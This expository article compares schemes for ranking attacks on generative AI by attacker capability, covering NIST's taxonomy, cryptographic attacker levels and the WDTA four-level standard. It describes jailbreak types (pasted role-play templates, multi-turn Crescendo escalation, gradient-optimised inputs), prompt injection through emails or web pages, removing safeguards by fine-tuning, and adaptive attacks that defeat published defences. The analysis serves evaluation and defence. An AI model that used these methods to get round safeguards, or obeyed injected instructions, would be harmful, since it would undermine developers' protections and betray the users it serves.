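# Ranking attacks on generative AI by the capability they require of the attacker

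## Attacks on generative models and the reasons for ranking them

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces text, images, audio or code. It can also produce actions when it is part of an agent, a system that lets the model operate software. Some attackers want output that the developer tries to block, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some want to make another person's assistant act against that person, and others want to obtain the data behind the model or the model itself.

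The demands on the attacker differ just as much. Pasting a prompt from a web forum takes a minute and no expertise, while computing an input from a model's internal numbers requires those numbers, the hardware, and someone who understands the method. Several schemes therefore sort attacks into capability levels, based on the minimum access to the system, knowledge of it, skill and effort needed to carry them out. Effort covers time, money, computing power, queries and people.

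### Where an attacker can act

The weights are the core of a deployed system. They are billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and training sets them in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual order (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A developer first trains the model on enormous amounts of data, much of it scraped from the internet, then fine-tunes it on smaller and better sets of examples, and then uses people's comparisons of its answers to reward the ones they prefer. The later stages include safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. The model can remain able to fulfil those requests after this training, and some attacks aim to make it do so.

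The developer adds other components around the weights. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's input. Classifiers, which are separate models, screen inputs and outputs for material that isn't allowed. Users reach the model through a chat window or an API (a connection for programs), and the operator may link the model to documents, web search, email or code execution.

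An attacker can intervene at each of these points. Vassilev and colleagues list four kinds of control without ranking them. Someone with control over training data can insert or alter examples before training. Query access lets an attacker submit inputs and study the answers; some APIs also reveal the probabilities behind an answer, or let the customer change how randomly the model picks its words. Resource control is the ability to change the documents or web pages that the model takes in while it works. Model control is the ability to change the weights, either through a fine-tuning service or because the developer has published them. An attacker who runs published weights on private hardware also avoids every classifier and account check around the developer's hosted version.

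Many security problems with language models arise because the models receive instructions and data together, as one stretch of text. The NIST taxonomy compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands that an attacker has entered as data.

### The basic attacks

A safeguard, or defence, is anything meant to stop harmful use or manipulation of a model. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that makes the model produce what its safeguards should block. Here the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and these divert the model from what its user or operator told it to do.

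Data poisoning takes place earlier, in training. Publishers of image training sets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pictures themselves. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and swap the pictures, so that a text-to-image model later trained from the list learns from the attacker's pictures. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same risk for text models. Their simple countermeasure is for the publisher to supply a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which the downloader checks.

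Training-data extraction gets a model to reproduce data it memorised in training, which can include people's phone numbers and email addresses. In weight theft, the attacker copies the model itself, most directly by breaking into the computers that hold it. Model extraction is a slower method in which the attacker reconstructs the model, or a working imitation of it, from its answers to many queries. Stealing a model is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who holds the weights can mount attacks that are impossible without them. A ranking therefore has to allow for an attacker's capability changing partway through an attack.

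### Threat models and success rates

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, defines this as a description of the attacker's goals and the capabilities and knowledge available for reaching them. The survey cautions that the attacker in a threat model is hypothetical and may have little to do with any real one. A test against "jailbreaks" hardly has a threat model until it specifies an attacker, such as "a user with a chat window who wants malware and has one afternoon."

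Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. For example, a tester might apply an attack to each of 100 harmful requests and pass the model's answers to a judge, which may be a person or another model. If the judge marks 12 answers as harmful, the rate is 12%.

That sounds simpler than it is, since testers must also decide what counts as one attempt. Suppose each of the 100 requests has a 2% chance of getting through on any single try. With one try each, about two succeed, and the rate is 2%. Now let the attacker try every request fifty times and count it as a success if any try works. The chance per request becomes 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The model and the requests are the same as before, and the attacker is merely more patient. (If two of the requests always got through and the other 98 never did, one try would again give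 2%, but so would fifty. The average alone does not settle what patience buys.)

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods had given one method many more attempts than the other. The comparison reported success rates of 89% and 31% on a version of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 sampled answers to a request succeeded, while the second had only one answer per request. With 392 tries, a request that gets through only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The same researchers then sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 harmful requests with no jailbreak, fifty times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had reached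 88% on that model, though under a slightly different judge. Repeating plain requests therefore worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak, which is a problem for any ranking that places sophisticated methods at a higher level.

The judge distorts the figure too. If α is the true share of successes, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

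Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on half the requests and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge errs differently on the two systems, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

None of this matters as much as who was attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed or adjusted for the particular defence. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Both sets of figures can be accurate. The low ones describe an attacker who reuses old material or runs a standard program without adjusting it, and the high ones describe an expert team with large computing resources. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026)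 argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because it can change with the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling even when the model stays the same.

### Earlier attempts to put attackers in order

The idea of ordering attackers is older than chatbots. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, drew a diagram for attacks on classifiers, models that sort inputs such as pictures into fixed classes. One axis held four goals: lowering the classifier's confidence, causing any wrong label, producing an input that gets a chosen label, and turning a particular input into one with a chosen wrong label. The other axis held five attackers:

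- one who has the training data and the complete network, weights included;
- one who has the network and its weights but not the data;
- one who has similar data and can train an imitation on it;
- one who can submit inputs and see the resulting labels, perhaps only a limited number of times;
- one who has a collection of inputs and labels but cannot choose the inputs.

The last two have counterparts in cryptography, where analysts distinguish an attacker who can have texts of their choice encrypted from one who only has some texts and their encrypted versions. The paper's attack required the network and its weights. It succeeded 97% of the time on images of handwritten digits, changing about 4% of each input on average. That figure applies to one cell of the diagram and doesn't measure how well an attacker without the weights would have done.

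Papernot and colleagues called their attackers "loosely organized" by decreasing strength. The fourth attacker can submit inputs to the model and build up a collection of inputs and labels, so it can do whatever the fifth can. The attacker with similar data is harder to rank against the fourth, because it has no access to the model and the fourth starts without data. Which of them is stronger presumably depends on how good the data is and how many inputs the model's owner allows.

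*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of ten years of research on adversarial machine learning, classifies attackers by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to evade the system, to make it useless for others or to get private information out of it. The paper writes knowledge as a list, θ = (D, X, f, w): the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four, and one with limited knowledge must estimate some of them. Even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows something in this framework. Someone trying to evade a malware detector has to know whether it examines a program's code or its behaviour, or their changes to the program will have no effect. Capability covers which data the attacker can alter and how far, since malware, for instance, must still work after it is altered.

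Biggio and Roli stated the best attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses, from all the alterations Φ(x) that their capability permits, the x′ that maximises A(x′, θ), where A measures progress towards the goal. A tester can also increase the attacker's capability gradually, for example by allowing larger changes to an image. Biggio and Roli recommended plotting a model's performance as the attack grows stronger, because a classifier that outperforms others without an attack may do worse than them under one.

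They also recalled a case from 2013 that looks a lot like the 12 defences. Two researchers, Šrndić and Laskov, built a detector for malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive evasion they could think of worked on only 0.025% of the files. They attributed this low rate to the detector's nonlinear mathematics, but their evasion method was suited to linear detectors. Biggio and colleagues then designed an attack for nonlinear ones, which Šrndić and Laskov later used to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

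### What generative models changed

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that much of this order was lost when research moved to large language models. Harmful output is harder to identify than a wrong label because "harmful" has no formal definition. Success therefore depends on a judge, and judges often count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is useless.

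The method of attack also changed. Against image classifiers, programs that followed the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes to the input have the most effect) found worse failures than people could. That kind of search is slow and unreliable on text, which is made of separate words rather than continuous values, and Rando and colleagues found that attacks people wrote by hand, using role-play, long conversations or ordinary persuasion, still worked better. Papernot's ordering holds in principle, because an attacker who has the weights can type the same words. But having the weights is no longer a good predictor of which attackers succeed, and someone who knows no mathematics but is good with words may do better than a laboratory's software.

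Attacks on generative models also need a different limit on the input from attacks on image classifiers. Researchers who attacked image classifiers agreed to change each pixel only slightly, often by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 255, because a larger change could alter the correct label. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, for example, is not an attack. In a jailbreak, the harmful answer is wrong whatever the input was, so the attacker may use any input, of any length or style, and may even retrain the model, since it need not stay useful for anything else. But allowing every input is too permissive, because a user who types out something dangerous and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing and reveals no meaningful weakness.

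Rando and colleagues address several objections. One is that limiting how much an attacker could change an image's pixels was always a toy problem, and that the field is finally studying real attackers. That seems right, but it leaves the field without a common measure. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They reply that this may be progress on the average case, while the worst case has barely improved. They recommend working on small, formally defined problems, at least when the aim is scientific understanding.

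A ranking by capability limits the attacker instead of the input. For a jailbreak, the limit might be fifty queries, a chat window and no programming. Nasr and colleagues instead gave their attackers ample computing power, which they point out is standard practice in security, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Their approach is reasonable, but none of the 12 defences they tested held. When every defence fails against the strongest attacker, people who must choose between defences need to know how hard each one is to break.

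### Who wants a ranking

Developers are the obvious users of such a ranking, because they need to decide which attackers their safeguards have to stop, and so what to work on over the next month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards against misuse. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-step plan. In the first step, AISI recommends that developers state clearly what requirements their safeguards should satisfy. Developers could express part of those requirements as a level of attacker capability that the safeguards must withstand.

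An evaluator, inside or outside the company, wants to know how strong an attacker the test imitated and what decision the result can support. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses the second question with an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. On the first, NIST warns that real adversaries continually look for new attacks and tailor them to their targets, and it recommends competitions among human attackers as one way for tests to keep up.

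Regulators have less control over the testing. Kaur observes that they have begun to treat such evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight. General rules already exist, such as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which sets security requirements for AI systems from design to end of life. A rule about resistance to attack would have to specify the attacker. Otherwise, each company could choose a weak one and report a low rate of successful attacks, and a regulator could not tell whether two companies that both report 2% had tested against the same attacker.

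## What a capability level is

A capability level briefly describes the attacker. It ranks an attack by the least capability needed to carry it out. Capability covers skill, effort and access to the system, and access here includes knowledge of the system.

*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026), a paper on programs that handle secret and untrusted data, notes that any system can defend against an adversary who does nothing and observes nothing, and that no system can defend against an omnipotent one. A capability level marks roughly where a real security claim falls between these extremes.

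### Levels of attacks and levels of attackers

Carrying out an attack can require less capability than inventing it. An expert may need weeks to find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, but anyone can paste it once it is on a forum. The attack's level is then that of the person pasting it, so publication can lower the level overnight without any change to the model.

The definition of a level must also specify what "suffices" means. It needs a target, since an attack that works on one model may fail on another, and a minimum success rate within a stated number of tries. The plain repeated requests of Chouldechova and colleagues would rank near the bottom if fifty tries were allowed, because they take little more than patience, but they might not count as a working attack if the first try had to succeed.

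If an attack begins with stealing the model's weights, its level should depend on what the attacker must have before the theft, and the theft counts towards skill and effort.

An assigned level reflects the least capability known to have been enough for the attack so far. Because less might also be enough, the level is an upper bound. If the system does not change, new findings can only lower the level, except when they correct an error.

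An attacker's level is the set of attacks open to them. Write S₁ for the attacks open to someone at level 1, S₂ for those open at level 2, and so on. The levels are nested if

S₁ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₃ ⊆ …

Each set Sₖ contains the one below it, so an attacker at any level can carry out every attack possible at the levels below. The level of an attack is the smallest k for which the attack belongs to Sₖ.

*Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* (2008), which studies how radio devices can tell which other devices are really nearby, uses the same idea. It calls one adversary stronger than another if the stronger one "can do everything" that the weaker one can. A proof that a task is impossible against the weakest adversaries therefore applies to all the others, as does a proof that a protocol is correct against the strongest. The paper also allows every adversary to remain silent, which matters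 because a stronger attacker can imitate a weaker one only if nothing forces them to use their extra powers. This is rarely a problem with generative models, since someone who has the weights can still choose to attack through prompts alone.

Nesting compares which attacks are available, and counting them is a poor substitute. *Quantifying Attacker Capability Via Model Checking Multiple Properties (Extended Version)* (2018) treats an attacker as a set of attacks and defines capability as the set of security properties they can break. One attacker is less capable than another if it can break only some of the properties the other can, and none that the other can't. In the paper's example, an attacker has n attacks that together reveal log n of a secret of size n. If the secret has 1,000 bits and the logarithm is to base 2, a thousand attacks reveal about ten bits. An attacker with a single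 attack that reveals the whole secret is stronger. Similarly, 500 variations on one role-play prompt may give an attacker less capability than one technique that works on its own.

### The precedent in cryptography

Cryptographers have long ranked attackers in nested levels. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, compared three kinds of attack on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it:

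- In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can encrypt any text they like. Nothing can prevent this, because the encryption key is public.
- In a non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also have encrypted texts decrypted, but only until they receive the one they are meant to break. Its nickname is the "lunchtime" attack, as though someone had borrowed the owner's machine over lunch.
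- In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker keeps this ability afterwards and may have anything decrypted except the target itself.

The attacker's task takes the form of a game. They submit two messages of equal length, receive the encryption of one of them, picked at random, and guess which one it is. Their advantage is

2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1,

which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. A scheme is secure against a kind of attack if every attacker of that kind with a feasible amount of computing time has only a negligible advantage.

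Security against a stronger attacker implies security against a weaker one. If a chosen-plaintext attacker could break a scheme, an attacker who can also have texts decrypted could break it by running the same attack. The converse is false. Bellare and colleagues mention RSA PKCS #1, a popular encryption scheme that the cryptographer Bleichenbacher had recently shown to be insecure against the lunchtime attack.

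This ranking of attackers holds only while the goal stays the same. Bellare and colleagues also considered an attacker who wants to alter the message rather than read it, by turning its encryption into the encryption of a related message. In a sealed auction, such an attacker could outbid a rival by one pound without learning the rival's bid. A scheme that prevents such alterations is called non-malleable.

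The two goals do not line up. Take a scheme that keeps messages private even from a lunchtime attacker, and change it so that it encrypts every message twice, once as it is and once with every bit flipped, and puts the two results side by side. Decryption uses only the first half. The new scheme is as private as the old one. But anyone who swaps the halves has produced a valid encryption of the flipped message, so the scheme fails to be non-malleable against even the weakest attacker. Bellare and colleagues also proved the reverse: a scheme can be non-malleable against the weakest attacker and still not keep messages private from the lunchtime attacker. Neither property implies the other. (At the top, the two goals meet again. A scheme that keeps messages private under the adaptive attack has all the other properties in the comparison.)

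A capability level for attacks on generative models has to specify the attacker's goal as well as the capability required. A chatbot may withstand an expert who tries to make it write malware but still follow instructions that a beginner has hidden in an email.

The strongest attacker in the series can have any text decrypted except the one they want. Bellare and colleagues defend this seemingly artificial scenario by noting that it arises in protocols for exchanging keys, and that such scenarios generally shouldn't be taken too literally. The scenarios are useful because a scheme that withstands them is safe to build on. Similarly, the top level in a ranking can be worth testing even if few developers will ever meet the attacker it describes, because it covers the attackers below.

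In cryptography, a defence that is secure against a more capable attacker is also secure against a less capable one. That inference is weaker for generative models, because a cryptographic proof covers every feasible attack of its kind, including those nobody has thought of, while a test of a generative model covers only the attacks the testers tried. A defence can stop an expert's elaborate attack and still fail against a simple one the expert didn't try. A test at a given level therefore has to count the best attack available at that level or any below it.

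Published success rates need not rise with capability. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, lists one attack that saw only the labels the classifier assigned and fooled it 99.49% of the time, and another that had all the classifier's parameters and succeeded 97.1% of the time. The two attacks used different measures of change to the images, so the gap means little. The levels are still nested, because an attacker with the parameters could also have run the labels-only attack.

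### Three example attacks

Three jailbreaks show where ranking gets difficult. All three aim to get a harmful answer from the same model. The public can use this model in a chat window or download its weights.

In attack A, the attacker pastes a role-play prompt that someone else has published. In attack B, an experienced attacker leads the model step by step towards the answer over many turns of conversation. In attack C, the attacker downloads the model's weights and runs a published optimisation program that searches for an input that makes the model comply.

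A, B and C are established types of jailbreak. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of threats to generative AI, sorts jailbreaks into five categories by how they work, and these three fall into the template-based, multi-turn and optimisation-based categories. The review cites a measurement in which some published templates succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Some of the templates stayed online for more than 240 days.

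The table scores each attack from 1 to 3 for access, skill and effort. The scores are illustrative and do not come from any published scheme.

| Attack | Access | Skill | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pasting a published role-play prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: a long conversation by an experienced person | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C: a published optimisation program, run on public weights | 3 | 1 | 2 |

An access score of 1 means the attacker needs only the chat window, and 3 means they need the weights. A skill score of 1 means they only have to follow simple instructions, and 3 means they need long practice. An effort score of 1 means a few minutes, 2 means hours of work or of rented computing, and 3 would mean weeks or a team. Attack C scores 3 for access because it uses the weights, even though anyone can download them. Its skill score of 1 is on the low side, since some people would struggle to install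 the program it uses. Before that program was written, the skill score would have been 3.

### Why capability is only partly ordered

A is the easiest of the three attacks because none of its scores is higher than the corresponding score for B or C, and at least one is lower. Anyone who can carry out B or C can also carry out A.

B and C have no such relation. Someone who is good at conversation but lacks an adequate computer can manage B but not C, while someone who can only follow an installation guide can manage C but not B. C therefore ranks above B by access but below it by skill.

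A capability (a, s, e) is at most (a′, s′, e′) if none of its scores is higher, that is, if a ≤ a′, s ≤ s′ and e ≤ e′. If one score is lower and another is higher, neither capability ranks above the other, so the order is partial.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, use this rule for attackers on OpenClaw, a system in which several AI agents can run commands on a computer. They describe an attacker with four numbers between 0 and 1:

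- how much of the network the attacker can reach;
- how far the attacker can shape the messages that the agents read;
- how much influence the attacker has over the agents' add-ons;
- how much access the attacker has to the machine itself.

If a weakness is open to one attacker, it is also open to any attacker whose four numbers are all at least as high. This is the nesting condition again, but it applies only when two attackers can be ranked this way. A stranger who publishes a malicious add-on and an employee with an account on the machine can't be, because each can do something the other can't.

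Even when attackers are ranked by access alone, some cannot be ranked against each other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum ordered the information that an attacker may have about a classifier, placing one piece above another if the attacker can work out the second from the first in a feasible time. The model's parameters are at the top. An attacker who has them can calculate the score the model gives to each label, and the scores show which label the model will choose. The parameters also rank above the model's exact architecture, meaning its layout without the trained numbers. But Fenaux and Kerschbaum could not rank the scores against the architecture, because each contains information that the other lacks. Papernot's 2015 diagram similarly did not rank an attacker with similar training data against one who could submit inputs.

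The gaps also affect the definition of a level, which assumes that a *least* sufficient capability exists. One set of scores may be enough for a single attack, but a goal can have more than one minimal requirement. If A no longer works on the model but B and C still do, the goal has two, (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2), and neither is lower than the other. If A starts working again, the goal has a single least requirement, because A's is below both others.

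*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) is a study of the same problem from the defender's side. A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, and its designer has to assume a few things, such as that a key remains secret. Mittal and Thakkar looked for the weakest assumptions under which a protocol achieves its goal, and found that there may be several answers. In one of their examples, a device proves its identity by encrypting a fresh number under two keys, one after the other. A forger needs both keys, so the designer can assume either that the first is secret or that the second is, and neither assumption is weaker than the other. The answer becomes unique if "at least one of the two keys is secret" counts as a single assumption. A ranking of attacks could likewise state a goal's requirement as "long practice and a chat window, or the weights and a published program," which would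 be accurate but would no longer be a single level.

Cryptographers have largely accepted such gaps for protocols. *Know Your Enemy* describes a framework in which analysts specify an adversary by combining separate rules, each for a different way of compromising keys or other secrets. Mittal and Thakkar describe tools that check a security claim against a whole lattice of adversaries, a partial order in which any two members have a lowest member above both and a highest member below both. The tools report every adversary against which the claim holds. Doing this for generative models would require many more tests, and the people who have to act on the results often want one number.

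### Ways to force a single line

The simplest way to get a single number is to rank attacks on one axis. Under a ranking by access, A and B are both at level 1 and C is at level 3. The levels are nested if the attacker at each level has unlimited skill and effort. This ranking ignores the difference between A and B, which may be the difference that matters most to a developer whose model is available only through a chat window. A ranking by skill puts A and C at the same level, and a ranking by effort puts B and C at the same level.

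Another way to assign a level is to take the attack's highest score, which puts A at level 1 and both B and C at level 3. Nesting holds here too if an attacker at level 3 scores 3 on every axis, but few people do. A person with scores of (1, 3, 2) can carry out B, a level 3 attack, but level 1 is the only level at which they can carry out every attack. The maximum also ignores every requirement except the hardest, so an attack that needs only the weights ties with one that needs the weights, an expert and several weeks.

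Adding the scores keeps some of that information. A gets 3 points, and B and C again tie, at 6 each. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, adds up points for factors such as time and expertise in a similar way. But a sum doesn't show where the points came from. An attack that scores 6 may require someone very skilled at persuading a model through a chat window, or a beginner with access to the model's weights, and a developer would defend against the two differently.

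A sum also breaks the nesting condition for individual attackers. The person who carries out B has six points but cannot carry out an attack that needs (3, 1, 1), which totals only five, because they do not have the weights. Someone who could do both B and C would need (3, 3, 2), or eight points. Attackers with the same total can have different capabilities, and no single attacker with six points can carry out every attack worth six points or fewer.

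The sum and the maximum can also rank two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose someone with a little experience adapts a program to send requests through an API for a few hours, an attack that scores (2, 2, 2). Its sum is 6 and its maximum is 2. An attack that scores (3, 1, 1) has a lower sum, 5, but a higher maximum, 3. Both rules also require the scales to be comparable, so that a 3 for access is as demanding as a 3 for skill. The sum also requires each step up to count the same. If long practice scored 5 instead of 3, B would rank above C under either rule.

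Weights make that assumption explicit. After defining their partial order, Jamshidi and colleagues also combine the four numbers into a weighted sum to plot risk against a single measure of attacker strength. They fixed the weights before the experiments, to reflect what companies realistically worry about. This prevented them from choosing weights to suit the results, but the weights could still be wrong.

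It helps to work out how much depends on the weights. With weights w for access, skill and effort, the difference between B and C is

score of B − score of C = 2 × (w for skill − w for access).

B ranks higher than C if skill has a larger weight than access, and C ranks higher if access has the larger weight. The weight for effort doesn't affect their order. A comes last under any positive weights. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring the security of cryptographic schemes, draws this distinction for attackers who face different costs. One scheme dominates another over a range of cost models if it is at least as secure under every model in the range. If the order reverses somewhere in the range, the two schemes are incomparable. By the same definitions, attacks B and C dominate A over all positive weights but are incomparable with each other unless someone can justify a narrower range.

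The remaining option is to ask experts to rank the attacks. Experts can allow for things that a formula misses, such as a beginner's persistence making up for a lack of skill. But their ranking does not show which considerations decided a close case, and another panel may order B and C differently. The ranking is also hard to update, because the panel has to meet again when someone publishes a program that automates an attack, whereas a scoring rule requires only one new skill score.

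Any reasonable method gives the same answer for A, but B and C have no inherent order, so their ranking depends on the method chosen. A ranking should therefore include the separate scores next to the level, so that readers with different priorities can reorder the attacks themselves.

### Other scales that use levels

Severity is how much harm a successful attack makes possible. It depends mostly on what the attacker asks for and what the model can do, and much less on the method. Attack A might produce an insulting poem or usable malware, and it takes a minute either way. Severity therefore needs its own axis. A combined score that rises with both difficulty and harm would be especially confusing, because easy and very harmful attacks, which are the most urgent to fix, would score in the middle.

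Other schemes rank attacks by the position of the component that the attacker targets. Zhang and colleagues propose five levels:

| Level | Kind of attack | What the attacker controls | Reach of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct prompt injection | The model's direct input | A single output |
| 2 | Jailbreaking | Specially crafted input | The current session |
| 3 | Indirect prompt injection | Documents or web pages that the model reads | Lasting changes to the system |
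| 4 | Exploitation of agents | Tools and their descriptions | Several connected systems |
| 5 | Attacks on groups of agents | Messages between agents | Several organisations |

(Direct prompt injection here means that someone types instructions into an application to override those of its operator.)

The levels follow the way AI systems have developed, from chatbots to agents that use tools and work together. Zhang and colleagues call the levels "partly orthogonal" and do not claim that an attacker has to go through them in order; a new agent may face a level 4 attack as soon as it is deployed.

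The scheme does not satisfy the nesting condition. Someone who plants instructions on a web page can carry out a level 3 attack on a stranger's assistant, but they cannot type into the stranger's chat window, as level 1 requires. A higher level does not imply more skill either, because writing a sentence on a web page may be easier than writing a long jailbreak. The last column also adds something like severity to the ranking.

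A, B and C would all be at level 2, although defences work much better against some than others. Zhang and colleagues report that a filter for improbable text catches about 90% of the inputs that one well-known optimisation program produces, but cannot catch jailbreaks written by people. They cite this contrast as evidence of a real step from level 1 to level 2. But their own table also puts the optimisation program at level 2, so the contrast is between two kinds of level 2 attack, those like C and those like B. The five levels can still help a developer see which parts of a system need protection, but they do not indicate how capable an attacker has to be.

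Assurance levels grade the defence. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, maintains the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalogue of 191 requirements that developers and auditors can check. Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 contains basic controls for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most systems in production. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other settings that need protection against sophisticated attacks.

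The level number measures how thorough the controls are, not whom the system can stop, even though the description of level 3 mentions attackers. For example, level 3 requires that the credentials an agent uses to identify itself change on a defined schedule. An auditor can confirm that without attacking anything, and the schedule would not stop attack A. A company could meet every requirement at level 3 and still have a model that a pasted prompt can defeat, and it would find this out only by testing such prompts.

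## Levels defined by access and information

Many schemes rank attacks by how much of the system the attacker can see and reach. The World Digital Technology Academy's (WDTA) *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) defines four numbered levels on this basis and prescribes a test for each. It is AI-STR-02 in a series of standards on AI safety. All 17 lead authors worked for Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment service Alipay, and the working group's co-chairs came from the Cloud Security Alliance, OpenAI and Anthropic. WDTA released the standard at an annual meeting of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, according to BestHub's *WDTA Releases International Standards for Generative AI and Large Language Model Safety*.

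There does not seem to be a second edition, and public results graded with the four levels seem to be rare. WDTA has since turned to agents. It launched a separate standard for testing single AI agents in July 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *WDTA Unveils AI STR Series for Secure Single AI Agent Testing*. TechNode Global's *WDTA Sets a New Global Benchmark for Single AI Agent Safety Testing* mentions pilot certifications in finance and healthcare.

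### The four levels of AI-STR-02

The standard sorts attacks on a finished language model by how complete the attacker's information is.

| Level | What the attacker has | Attacks listed |
|---|---|---|
| L1, random | Nothing in particular | Ordinary questions, reworded and generated in bulk |
| L2, blind-box | Knowledge of attack methods | Role-play and other overriding instructions; jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones; false premises; disguised requests; lookalike characters and overlong sentences |
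| L3, black-box | Knowledge of an open model, or the tested model's replies | Inputs developed on open models; inputs that another model rewrites in response to the replies |
| L4, white-box | The tested model's parameters and gradients | Inputs computed by following the gradients |

Most researchers use "black-box" for any attack without access to the weights and internal computations, which covers L1, L2 and L3. Splitting that group makes sense for a company whose model is available only through a chat window, because all its attackers are black-box and it needs some way to tell them apart.

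One problem with the split is that L1 hardly fits the standard's own definition of an adversarial attack, which requires inputs with deliberate disturbances. The L1 questions have none; one example asks who Donald Trump is. L1 is still worth testing as a baseline, because plain requests can succeed if someone repeats them often enough, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2.

L2 requires knowledge of attack methods, not information about the tested model. An attacker may know every published jailbreak but nothing about the model, or have its weights but know no jailbreaks. The step from L1 to L2 is therefore an increase in expertise, while the step from L3 to L4 is an increase in access. The levels are nested only if every attacker at L3 and L4 also knows the attack methods required at L2.

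Conversational attacks are harder to place. The standard describes L3 as the level at which the attacker can interact with the model conversationally, but it lists multi-turn attacks under L2. Its example is Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually approaches the forbidden one. People who use Crescendo usually read each reply before deciding how to continue, so they rely on the information that defines L3. Vassilev and colleagues call Crescendo adaptive and note that a second language model can write the messages. That version would belong at L3, with the other attacks in which a model rewrites inputs in response to replies. Automating the messages would therefore move the attack from L2 to L3, even though it uses the same information.

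A small fix would be to use "blind-box" when the attacker prepares every message in advance and "black-box" when later messages depend on earlier replies. A scripted conversation would then stay at L2, while one that adapts to the replies would move to L3. This boundary would reflect a difference in capability, because an attacker who sees the replies can drop what fails and build on what works.

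L3 would still combine two kinds of attacker, neither of which ranks above the other, because each has information the other lacks. One has studied an open model and sends the target a finished input without having seen any of its replies. The other has never used an open model and learns only from the target's replies.

At L4, the top level, AI-STR-02 lists only attacks that compute an input. The most direct attack for someone with the weights is to retrain the model until it stops refusing, but the standard omits this because it focuses on attacks against a model in use, not changes to the model.

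Attack A, the pasted role-play prompt, is at L2. Attack B, the long conversation, is at L2 by the list of methods but at L3 by the definition. Attack C is at L4 because it uses the tested model's own weights. If the same attacker then tries the text C produced, unchanged, on another company's closed model, that attack is at L3. If the attacker posts the same text online and a stranger pastes it into a chat window, the stranger's attack looks most like L2.

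### Control and knowledge as separate lists

The NIST taxonomy avoids these problems by not ranking anything. It lists the four kinds of control described earlier and treats the attacker's knowledge of the system separately.

| Capability in the NIST taxonomy | Attacks that use it | Nearest level in AI-STR-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Data poisoning | None |
| Query access | Direct prompt injection, extraction of the system prompt, model extraction | L1 to L3 |
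| Resource control | Prompt injection through documents or web pages | None |
| Model control | Model poisoning, removal of safeguards by fine-tuning | None; L4 reads the weights but does not change them |

Three of the four WDTA levels subdivide a single NIST capability, and an attacker who plants instructions in an email fits none of the four. This gap matters most for agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the usual access models to agents and finds that several high-impact attacks, in particular prompt injection and the abuse of an agent's tools, need only black-box access. Persistent backdoors and precise corruption of a model's reasoning often need more access. The paper presents access models as a way to judge the severity of security flaws, but its findings suggest that access is a poor guide to severity.

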